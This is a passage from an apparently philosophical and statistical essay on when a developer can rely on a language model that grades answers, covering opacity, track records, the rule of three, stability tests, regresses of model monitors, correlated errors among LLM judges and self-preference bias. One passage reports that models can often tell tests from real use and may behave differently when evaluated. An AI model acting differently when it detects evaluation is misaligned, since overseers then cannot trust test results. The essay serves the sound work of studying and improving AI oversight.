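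Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that nobody has worked out when technology-based beliefs are justified, and suggests classifying beliefs by what the recipient does with the output. A recipient who takes the output at face value treats its source as a testifier, while one who infers something else from it treats the source as an instrument, even if the source is a person. In one of Iizuka's examples, an alien who sees all colours reversed sincerely says that the sky is yellow, and a researcher who has studied him concludes that it is blue. ChatGPT can be useful in the same way. When translating philosophy into Japanese, it often renders the technical term "defeat" with an everyday word for losing, and a philosopher who knows this can substitute the right word.

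A source can be useful in this way even if it is rarely right. It has to be stable, the user needs good grounds for thinking it is, and she has to convert its outputs reliably. A clock that is always ten minutes fast will do, but one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast won't.

The developer can treat her average in this way. In the earlier example, 78% of version B's answers were right, but B scored 81.8% because the model passed 35% of its wrong answers and failed 5% of its right ones. If she knows these two rates, a and b, she can rearrange the formula for the score m to recover the true share p:

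p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.818 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35 − 0.05) = 0.78.

Version A's score of 80% was already correct, so she now ships A, the better version. But the method depends on stable error rates. If the model starts to pass 45% of B's wrong answers while she still assumes 35%, B's score rises to 84%. Her corrected figure for B then rises to about 82%, above A's 80%, so she ships B.

She can't correct individual marks this way, because she doesn't know which ones are incorrect. If her program also blocks every answer marked "wrong", she is accepting those marks without correction. So the same model can be an instrument in one part of a pipeline and something closer to a testifier in another.

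Iizuka points out that a reader who takes outputs at face value can still filter them. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's statements are true, and a reader judges each one correctly 90% of the time and believes only those she judges true. By the earlier formula for hearers who filter what they are told, about 93% of the statements she believes are true. In a pipeline with no reader or other filter, the share of true statements stays at 60%. The 90% is an assumption, though, and Iizuka notes that nobody yet knows whether people's filters work on AI, particularly since people tend to see human traits in programs that lack them.

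A model is easier to test than a human source. A developer can ask it the same question with slight changes as often as she likes, whereas asking a colleague fifty times would be rude. If the model grades answers, for example, she could pad some of them without changing their content and see whether the marks change. Many people also use the same models, so they can share the quirks they find.

### Can anyone take responsibility for an opaque model?

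Koskinen is less optimistic, for reasons to do with responsibility. Many philosophers think science depends on trust, because scientists can't check all of their colleagues' work. They also think it makes sense to trust only someone who can take responsibility for what she does. Ordinary instruments fit this view, because a scientist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who do.

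According to Koskinen, many AI systems are what Humphreys calls essentially opaque, meaning that human minds are too limited for anyone to know everything that bears on whether the systems' outputs are right. No accountable person fully grasps such a system, so a scientist who relies on it has nobody to trust, and her reliance is "blind".

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists can rely on opaque simulations if there is enough evidence that they are reliable, such as validation tests, robustness checks and a history of successful use. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that their account leaves out responsibility.

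Koskinen seems to ask for more understanding than responsibility requires. Nobody in Galileo's day fully understood how a telescope worked. People could find out later, but that didn't help an astronomer deciding whether to believe what he saw. If the astronomer's reliance wasn't blind, someone can responsibly use or maintain a device without fully understanding it. A hospital technician takes responsibility for the thermometers by testing them, though she may know very little about infrared sensors.

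The argument is stronger when it concerns value judgments. A grading model can pass wrong answers or fail right ones, and the right balance between these errors depends on how much harm each does. The designer of an ordinary instrument can choose such a balance and defend it. In a trained model, the balance may result from the training examples, without anyone having decided how many wrong answers it is acceptable to pass. The developer can measure the balance and try to change it, for instance by instructing the model to be stricter.

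### What carries over to the grading model

"Instrument" is probably the least misleading label for an AI component whose outputs nobody reads, as long as it doesn't suggest that the model has a known working range. Burge's presumption is hard to apply because it depends on an intelligible message having a rational source, and people disagree about whether a language model is one.

The argument from social norms, which relied on liars' guilt and fear of exposure, doesn't apply to models either. As far as anyone knows, a model feels no guilt when it gives a wrong mark, and it has no friends or income to lose. Training does penalise errors, in the sense that the program reduces them by changing the weights, but this is more like adjusting a thermometer than shaming a liar.

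The model's maker has a reason to make the model accurate, because it could lose business otherwise. But customers leave because of faults they notice, and nobody is reading these marks. If the model passes too many long answers, the maker may never hear a complaint.

Goldberg's point about makers applies better to AI components. A nurse may expect to be told if a thermometer's maker switches it to Fahrenheit, and it seems fair for a developer to expect a warning before a model's maker replaces it with a different one under the same name. This depends on whether makers have a settled practice of giving such warnings, or are at least obliged to give them. Freiman agrees that responsibility belongs to the people and institutions behind a system, but leaves open how to divide it among the many who contribute.

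The developer also can't expect the maker of a general-purpose language model to know how often it will mark version B's answers wrongly. A thermometer's manufacturer knows that nurses will use it to measure body temperature, but the model's maker has probably never seen her company's returns policy or the answers being marked. She chose the task and wrote the instructions, and her colleagues see only the average. If anyone is to find out where the marks are wrong, she or someone she asks will have to do it, as the technician would in the hospital.

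## Can a track record warrant relying on a model nobody can inspect?

A hospital technician can find out how accurate a thermometer is without knowing how its sensor works. If the developer tests her grading model the same way, she will have a record of how often its marks were right, but she won't know how it arrived at them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record is enough to justify relying on the model. Statisticians have worked out how much one can infer from a record of a given length.

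### What makes a process opaque

On the usual definition, from Humphreys (2009), a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) explains this using Humphreys's comparison with mathematical proof. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, checking the steps that matter and skipping the trivial ones, but nobody can go through every step of a long computation this way.

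Humphreys had earlier blamed opacity on speed, writing in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. This explanation fits a simulation better than a language model, because someone could work through every multiplication behind the model's mark and still not know what rule it had followed. Either way, Humphreys concluded that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency, and he turned to reliabilism.

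### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018) defend relying on opaque simulations by applying reliabilism to computations, a view they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism alone would justify a developer in relying on a model she had never tested, as long as it happened to be accurate. But Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that Durán and Formanek also require people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, couldn't give such reasons. Durán and Formanek accept reasons from four sources, which would apply to the grading model roughly as follows.

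- Verification and validation: the pipeline sends the model the right policy with each answer, and the model's marks agree with those of experts.
- Robustness analysis: the mark stays the same if someone pads an answer without changing its content.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use: other companies have used the model for similar grading, and their failures count too.
- Expert knowledge: someone who understands such models, and someone who understands the returns policy, have judged that it suits the task.

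Durán now sorts such evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types: technical performance, such as a low error rate; how well the algorithm implements the relevant concepts and theories; and scrutiny by a wider community, through debate, trials and attempts to replicate results. To show why technical performance isn't enough, he uses the example of a network that Wu and Zhang described in 2016 and 2017. They reported that it could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. But the network used no theory of what makes people commit crimes, and its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs. Similarly, if the developer's instructions don't say whether an answer can be "right" when it omits an important exception, agreement with a few experts may not mean much.

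Schmidt and Blatt object that the process being assessed for reliability must include the person as well as the computer. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. They accept that it can make sense to assess a fully automated system on its own, which seems right for marks that only another program receives. But the developer reads the average, so whether her belief about which version is better is reliable depends partly on whether she knows that the model may mark one version more leniently than the other.

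### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys later argued that reliabilism doesn't suit neural networks, because they can make what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors. Suppose that once in 10,000 marks the grading model passes an answer telling a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use. This lowers its accuracy only from 92% to 91.99%, but Humphreys would say that the developer should stop regarding the model as reliable, since a bad enough error undermines the belief that a source knows what it is talking about.

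Durán discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a flight. Its guidance software failed when converting a number into a format too small to hold it. The code came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked.

In reply to Humphreys, Durán argues that one such error need not end our reliance on an algorithm. If it doesn't recur when we run the algorithm again under similar conditions, we were probably unlucky. If it does recur, the fault is systematic, and the right response depends on what was wrong with the evidence of reliability. The evidence may hold only in some conditions, as with face recognition that fails when people wear surgical masks. Users should stop relying on the algorithm until people stop wearing masks or someone fixes it. If the evidence was of the wrong kind, as with the criminal faces, they should replace it with something better. Sometimes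 the relevant evidence is missing because nobody thought to look for it. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants the medical community to scrutinise critical outputs like this one and override them where necessary.

The rerun test works badly for language models. If the developer sets her model to always give its most probable output, it will usually repeat any mistake on the same text, so nearly every error will count as systematic. If she allows some randomness, the model might pass the heater answer one time in five. A second run would then be correct 80% of the time, and she would attribute the error to chance even though the model was passing a fifth of such answers.

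More seriously, all of Durán's remedies begin after somebody has noticed the error. The rocket's explosion was obvious, but nobody reads the developer's marks, and she might not learn of a problem with the heater until there is a fire.

But Humphreys seems too strict. No doctor has a perfect record, and Durán reasonably asks whether Humphreys expects more than any theory of knowledge could deliver. To make a decision, the developer can weight errors by their cost. If an ordinary wrong mark costs £1 and the heater mark £20,000, the 800 ordinary errors cost her £800 a day in total, and the single serious one costs 25 times that. This gives her good reason not to rely on the model to block dangerous answers, but one mark in 10,000 makes almost no difference to which version has the better average.

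Schmidt and Blatt go further and argue that the stakes affect whether the belief itself is justified. In a standard example, you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you decide to deposit a cheque tomorrow. We might say that you know the bank will be open if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Other philosophers say that you know in both cases, but should still check when the stakes are high. Both sides would tell the developer not to rely on 91.99% accuracy where safety is concerned.

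### Why accuracy on a test isn't enough

Duede's doubts about past accuracy also apply to ordinary errors. He argues first that deep learning as a whole has no useful track record, because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a model. A particular model does have a track record, because its makers hold back some randomly chosen examples during training and test the model on them afterwards. A high score is good evidence of how the model will do on further examples from the same source, but Duede gives two reasons why it is weaker evidence of how the model will do in real use.

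Equally accurate models can behave very differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They then gave the networks stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal particular weaknesses. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, networks with equivalent scores on examples held back from training performed differently on the stress tests.

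The variation between networks rules out a more familiar explanation, that the training data was misleading. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. We would expect every network trained on those pictures to rely on the marks too. When the networks differ, the data must have been compatible with several patterns, and arbitrary choices settled which one each network learned.

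Suppose the developer can choose between two grading models that each agree with experts on 92% of her test answers. One checks the number of days in an answer against the policy. The other passes almost any answer that gives a definite number of days, because such answers were nearly always right in the test. If the product team rewrites version B to give a number every time, the first model will work as before and the second will pass nearly every answer. Their test scores give her no reason to prefer one to the other. D'Amour and colleagues studied networks trained for a single task, whereas a general-purpose language model may never have been trained to grade answers about returns. But she faces the same difficulty when she chooses between two such models, or two sets of instructions, that score equally well.

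Duede's other reason is that unusual cases can be individually rare but common in total. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd question, and each turns up once in 10,000 answers. Together they make up a tenth of the answers. A random test of 300 answers will include about 30 answers to odd questions, so at least about 970 of the 1,000 kinds will go untested.

This doesn't show that deep-learning models are unreliable, as Duede says, or that the developer has to look inside her model. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that need only inputs and outputs. The developer could score the model separately on different types of question, test it on answers from a new source, or give it pairs of answers that differ in a single respect. The results would still be a track record, though a more varied one than a single score.

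### Which process has the track record?

When she scores types of question separately, she has to decide which score applies to a given mark. Suppose 9,000 of the day's answers are about policy, and the model marks 95% of them correctly. The other 1,000 involve working out a refund, and it marks only 65% correctly. Overall, it is right 92% of the time. When it marks a refund calculation "right", the process that produced the mark is 92% reliable if we describe it as "this model", but 65% reliable if we describe it as "this model on refund calculations".

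Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it also arose in the case of the woman who believed sellers' claims about their own goods. Durán quotes Stefan Buijsman, who thinks that any answer about reliability requires a method for setting the range of cases over which to measure it. The narrowest description, "this model on this answer", doesn't help, because if the model always gives that answer the same mark, it is either always right or always wrong.

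A model's accuracy can vary over time as well as by subject. During a sale, refund calculations might rise to 3,000 a day, and the model's accuracy would fall to 86% even though the model had not changed. Its record on this month's inputs can therefore differ from its overall record.

A sensible rule for the developer is to use the narrowest description that she can recognise in advance and has enough data to measure. She can pick out refund calculations, so she shouldn't rely on the 92% figure for them. She can use the rule to choose a figure, but it doesn't explain what reliability consists in, since it depends on how much data she has.

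### What 300 clean checks can show

Suppose the developer finds a better model, and a colleague checks 300 of its marks, chosen at random, without finding a mistake. It is tempting to conclude that the model hardly ever errs. If its true error rate is q, however, the probability of no errors in n independent checks is (1 − q)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we can set this probability to 5%:

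(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

When q is small, (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−nq), so

q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean checks, the upper limit is 1%, which would mean 100 wrong marks a day. The limit has 95% confidence because, if the error rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to one wrong mark a day, the colleague would need 30,000 clean checks, or 150 days of checking at 200 a day.

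The limit is also an average across all kinds of case. Only about 30 of the 300 marks would be for refund calculations, so the clean record is consistent with an error rate of nearly 10% on those. A case as rare as the recalled heater has a 97% chance of not appearing among the 300.

For many purposes a limit of 1% is good enough. The difficulty arises when failures have to be extremely rare, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show for aircraft and other safety-critical systems. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, that failures occur at a constant average rate, and that we begin with no idea what the rate is. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

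t₀ / (t + t₀).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have the same chance over a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one data set from Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

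Other kinds of evidence help less than one might hope. If a way of building software has succeeded in all eight projects so far and we know nothing else about it, similar reasoning gives it a 9/10 chance of succeeding in the ninth. The developer could reason similarly about a model's maker whose last eight models all worked well for her. An observer can be nearly certain after a short test only if they were nearly certain before it, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone's experience of software justifies such prior confidence.

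Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and say that its basic message still holds. They deny having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford. Faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but they shift the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever judges whether an output was correct. The developer depends on her colleague to judge the outputs. If he notices only half of the wrong marks, his 300 clean checks allow an error rate of up to 2%, not 1%.

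### From the test to ordinary use

All of these figures apply only if the model in use is the one she tested and is doing the same kind of work. A change in the inputs, like the one during the sale, can break the second condition. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. The developer could do a little better during the sale, because she knew the accuracy for each type of question and could work out the new average, but she couldn't do that for a type she had never tested.

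The model may also change. If its provider replaces it overnight under the same name, her 300 clean checks were of a model she no longer uses. Regular retesting, like the hospital's recalibration of its thermometers, works better for slow changes than for sudden ones like this. Repairs to ordinary software raise the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so earlier evidence counts for little until the new version has run for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

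Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a careful test can misrepresent how they behave in use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

The developer can guard against a silent update by asking the provider for a version of the model that won't change. She can also have the model mark the same 300 answers every morning and compare the new marks with the old ones. Nobody has to read anything unless a mark changes. If none change, she can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the model would now mark fewer than 1% of similar answers differently.

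### Stable recommendations and stopped clocks

The morning comparison tests whether the marks are stable, not whether they are right. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes stability as a basis for reliance where nobody can check the truth, as with many business decisions. In the paper, "warrant" means how widely a recommendation holds up when the question changes. For example, a manager might ask a language model whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. An automatic procedure then repeats the question, rewords it, and asks about narrower, broader and related cases. The first applicable row in the table determines the category.

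| The model changes its recommendation when asked | Category |
|---|---|
| The same question again, or an equivalent one | No Warrant |
| About a narrower case, such as engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| About a broader or related case, such as high-school students | Basic Warrant |
| None of these | Strong Warrant |

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 questions whose answers were hard to verify. GPT-5.6 Sol got No Warrant on 25 of them and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 81. The categories captured something that the models' stated confidence did not. Two models said they were 100% confident about whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their recommendation when asked again.

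Human participants tended to agree with each other more on questions where a model's recommendation was more stable, and the link was statistically significant for six of the seven models. But agreement is a poor measure of truth, since the participants split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. A smaller test of six models provides better evidence. It used 30 other questions for which experts had picked the better option, and whenever a model rose above No Warrant on one of them, its recommendation matched the experts' choice.

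The obvious objection to Vardi and Sedoc's procedure is that it tests only whether the recommendation stays the same, and a wrong answer can stay the same too. Russell's stopped clock shows 3:15 however often we look at it and whatever we want to know the time for. The procedure is based partly on the work of philosophers such as Sosa, who hold that a belief has good standing if it would have stayed true in slightly different circumstances, which is more than staying the same. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant every time, and suggest that organisations try out models on varied questions and look for any that get uniformly high or low categories.

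This check would catch a stopped clock, but not a model with one fixed bias. Suppose a model always picks the longer of two answers. Its choice will be stable when one answer is clearly longer and may change when they are about the same length. Its categories will vary from question to question, as a good model's should, so the check will miss the bias.

Iizuka's clock that always runs ten minutes fast is more useful than a stopped one, because its reading changes with the time. The developer likewise needs stable error rates, not just stable marks, to correct her average. In discussing automated job interviews, *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) similarly treats stability as a property of the procedure, not as independent evidence that an assessment is valid. It adds that a stability test depends on someone judging correctly which inputs are equivalent, and that a mistake there can hide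 a real inconsistency.

Instability is more informative than stability, at least where there is a right answer. If the developer has the model mark 1,000 answers in two equivalent wordings, and 100 pairs get different marks, at least one mark in each of those pairs must be wrong. So at least 100 of the 2,000 marks, or 5%, are wrong. If every pair agrees, the error rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

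She can learn more from stability if experts have already marked some of the answers. Suppose their marks show that the model is right 97% of the time when its marks are stable and 60% of the time when they aren't. She could then send the unstable cases to a person and rely on the model for the rest. But the 97% comes from the answers the experts marked, so it will mislead her if the questions or the model change.

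## What warrants relying on the monitor, when the monitor is another model?

The developer's colleague can read about 200 marked answers a day, so nobody sees the other 9,800. A second language model could monitor the grading model by checking all of the answers and holding back any marks it disagrees with, but nothing would be monitoring the second model.

### The regress of monitors

If every source needs a monitor, then a model that monitors another model needs its own monitor, and so on. People face a similar regress with their own senses. Sosa presents it as a dilemma about whether a source can give someone knowledge only if she already knows that it is reliable. If so, she must know that her perception is reliable before she can learn anything by perceiving, and it is hard to see how she could find that out without using perception. If not, she can apparently use a source's own outputs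 to show that it is reliable.

Crispin Wright, commenting on Sosa, argues that the first half of the dilemma threatens any general requirement to monitor. Telling the time from a clock presupposes that the clock hasn't stopped, and every other way of finding something out has its own presuppositions. If people needed a separate warrant for each presupposition, they could never get one warrant without first getting another. People who couldn't check their sources would know nothing, and even those who could would have to complete an endless series of checks before they knew anything.

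This is a strong objection to requiring people to have warrant for believing that their sources are reliable. It is weaker against Fricker, and against Goldberg and Henderson, because a hearer can be disposed to notice a smirk without having established that she is. But the developer is deciding whether to rely on the second model, so she needs some reason to think it works.

She wouldn't need an endless series of monitors if each one caught most of the errors that the one before it missed. Suppose the grading model makes 500 wrong marks a day and each monitor misses 5% of the errors that reach it. One monitor leaves 25 errors, and a second leaves about one. So in practice, how much the regress matters depends on how often the monitors miss the same errors.

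### Where the regress could stop

Burge's default entitlement would stop the regress at the first model if it covered models, which is doubtful. Wright defends another kind of entitlement, which he describes as rational trust. Every inquiry takes something untested for granted, and testing it would mean taking the same thing, or something like it, for granted. For example, someone who tries to justify a basic rule of logic may end up using that rule. Wright concludes that it can be rational to accept such presuppositions without evidence.

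That is hard to extend to a grading model, though it may be right about logic and eyesight. An expert can test the model by marking 300 answers and comparing her marks with the model's. She has to assume that her eyesight is reliable, but that is much safer than assuming that a model she has never tested is accurate. Wright also says that his kind of entitlement has no direct connection with how likely something is to be true, whereas the developer needs to know roughly how often the second model is wrong.

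Sosa's own answer is that beliefs can support each other, as in a web, provided the web is properly attached to the world. Wright doubts that this helps much. If someone is unsure whether the lighting is normal, she can't be any surer that a wall is red, so the wall's red appearance does little to reassure her about the lighting. Two models that agree support each other in this way. If both have an old copy of the returns policy, they can agree about every answer and be wrong about many of them. Something else, such as an expert's marks, has to attach their verdicts to the world.

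The developer could therefore end the chain of monitors at a source that someone has vetted by other means, just as a hospital checks its thermometers against a laboratory's reference. But a chain that seems to end with people may mostly end with another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test of a code-grading model on 54 directories. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against the experts had labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement was between two models. All the agents and judges also came from a single model family. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses and recommends repeating the work with other families.

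### Easy knowledge

The second half of Sosa's dilemma is about using a source to establish its own reliability. Jonathan Vogel's example is a driver who has never checked her fuel gauge. She sees that it reads half full, believes that the tank is half full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After 50 such readings she has a record of 50 successes, and she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. She has learned nothing about the gauge's reliability, because a needle stuck at half would have given her the same record.

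Reliabilists find it hard to say where she went wrong. On their view, if the gauge is in fact reliable, each of her beliefs about the fuel is justified. She can also see what the gauge reads, and she needs only simple logic to combine the reading with her belief about the fuel. Stewart Cohen named the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge, and it can arise from a single observation. Someone who sees a red wall could infer that it isn't a white wall under a red light. The conclusion follows, but they can't tell that it is true just by looking at the wall.

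Wright replies that looking at the wall gives her warrant to believe that it is red only if she may already take normal lighting for granted, so the inference can't supply warrant for that assumption. He also replies to the driver that results support a claim only if the person collecting them could have detected results that went against it. The driver would have counted every wrong reading as right.

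Wright notes that a strict reliabilist may not be able to use this reply, because it depends on what the driver could tell from her own point of view. But a reliabilist can say that bootstrapping leads the driver to conclude that her gauge is reliable whether or not it is, so it can't distinguish good gauges from bad ones. He would have to admit, though, that where nearly all gauges work, the method seldom produces a false belief.

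A developer is bootstrapping if she asks the grading model whether its own marks are correct and counts each "yes" as a success. Unlike the gauge, the model may contradict its first mark and so reveal an error. But if it passed an answer because the answer was long, it will probably approve the mark for the same reason. Asking another model from the same family helps only if that model makes different mistakes.

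### How often do two models make the same mistake?

Suppose that two graders are each wrong 5% of the time. The probability that both are wrong about the same answer is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong).

If the graders' errors are independent, both mark the same answer incorrectly in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or 25 answers out of 10,000. If the second grader errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, the share is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, or 300 answers. A mark can only be "right" or "wrong", so two incorrect marks on the same answer always match, and the monitor does not flag them.

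Graders that share errors also agree more often. The independent pair would disagree on 950 answers a day, and the other pair on only 400. A developer who chose the pair that agreed more often would therefore choose the worse one.

Language models share errors more often than independent sources would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, and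 so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The random baseline is easy to exceed, since some wrong answers are tempting, and human students would probably exceed it too. Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The developer needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is, which is what the 60% in the example above measures.

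Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They had to use multiple-choice questions, so it is less certain that the pattern holds for free-text answers.

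Studies of panels, in which several models vote, come closer to what the developer needs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

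k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine judges and r = 0.39, that is 2.2, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so some of these "errors" may be defensible. But the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes, so the models shared errors much more than people did.

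Results for other panels are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online products, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using a different family reduced the correlation but left much of it.

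If two graders are each wrong a share e of the time and their errors have correlation r, the second is also wrong on a share e + r(1 − e) of the cases the first gets wrong. The table applies this formula to these correlations, with e = 5%. It is only a rough guide, because the correlation may be different for graders this accurate.

| Correlation of errors | Share of the first grader's errors that the second repeats | Both wrong, per 10,000 | Disagreements, per 10,000 | Error rate where they agree |
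|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5% | 25 | 950 | 0.3% |
| 0.34 (different families in *SynthAVE*) | 37% | 185 | 630 | 2.0% |
| 0.53 (same family in *SynthAVE*) | 55% | 275 | 450 | 2.9% |
| 0.58 | 60% | 300 | 400 | 3.1% |

So the 60% in the example is pessimistic for models from different families but close to what we might expect from siblings.

It is less clear whether a panel is better than its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, against 71.8% for the best judge, and was less accurate than the best judge on two other datasets. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Voting probably does worst when one model is much better than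 the rest, but the developer needs some known correct answers to tell which model that is.

### Do models favour their own answers?

A model may be a particularly poor monitor of its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

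How often a model ranks its own answer first would have been a misleading measure of self-preference, because it also depends on how good the answer is. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other models usually ranked it first too. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but it still ranked its own weak answers slightly higher than the other models did.

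Naming the authors slightly reduced the bias, so hiding their names isn't a remedy. The models may apply the same standards when they rank as when they write. If a model's standards favor mentioning a rare side effect, it will mention it and rank answers that do so higher. Those standards could be right. The study shows that models consistently rank their own answers higher than other models do, but because the doctors' review was incomplete, it doesn't show whose ranking is better.

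Using a different model from the same family as the judge doesn't remove the bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open-weight models. No model judged its own answers, but answers still got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The gap remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for people's verdicts on a subset of the answers. It shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable each judge found the text, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that judges favour familiar wording.

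The bias also extends beyond model families. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models score free-text answers from 39 models. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to its own. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

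This matters most to the developer if the two versions of her product use different models. If version B runs on a model from the same family as the grader and version A doesn't, a small bias towards B could outweigh A's true lead of two points. A second grader from that family would probably share the bias and make the same mistake.

### How many human marks can a model save?

Since one model can't establish that another is reliable, the developer still needs people to mark some answers, but she can use a model to get by with fewer of these marks. She takes the model's average mark over thousands of answers and subtracts the average amount by which its marks exceed her colleague's on the answers both have marked. If the model's average for version B is 82%, but its marks are on average four points higher than her colleague's on the shared answers, her estimate is 78%.

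Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much this kind of correction can save. If there are far more model marks than human ones, the best method makes each human mark worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

marks, where ρ is the correlation between the human's marks and the model's. They prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, this figure can't exceed two. So 200 human marks can do the work of at most 400, however many answers the judge marks. In their experiments, the saving was greater than this only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

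If the grading model's error rates stay the same, it becomes less useful for measuring the product as the product improves. In the earlier example, 80% of version A's answers were right, and the grading model passed 20% of the wrong answers and failed 5% of the right ones. This gives ρ = 0.75, so 200 human marks combined with the model's marks are worth about 460 human marks alone. If the product improves until 95% of its answers are right, more than half of the model's "wrong" marks are mistakes, and the 200 human marks are worth only about 300.

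A judge's scores need correction even when it agrees closely with experts. Dorner and colleagues show that, when comparing two versions, a judge agreeing with experts on 92% of answers could overstate one version's score by eight points and understate the other's by eight. Agreement alone therefore guarantees that the judge ranks the better version first only if the true gap is more than 16 points.

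A judge can even get a ranking exactly backwards. Suppose it grades other models' yes-or-no answers against its own, and each of those models gets right every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge counts each extra right answer as a mistake, so the best model comes last. Kim and colleagues found a milder effect in practice, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

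### What makes a second check informative

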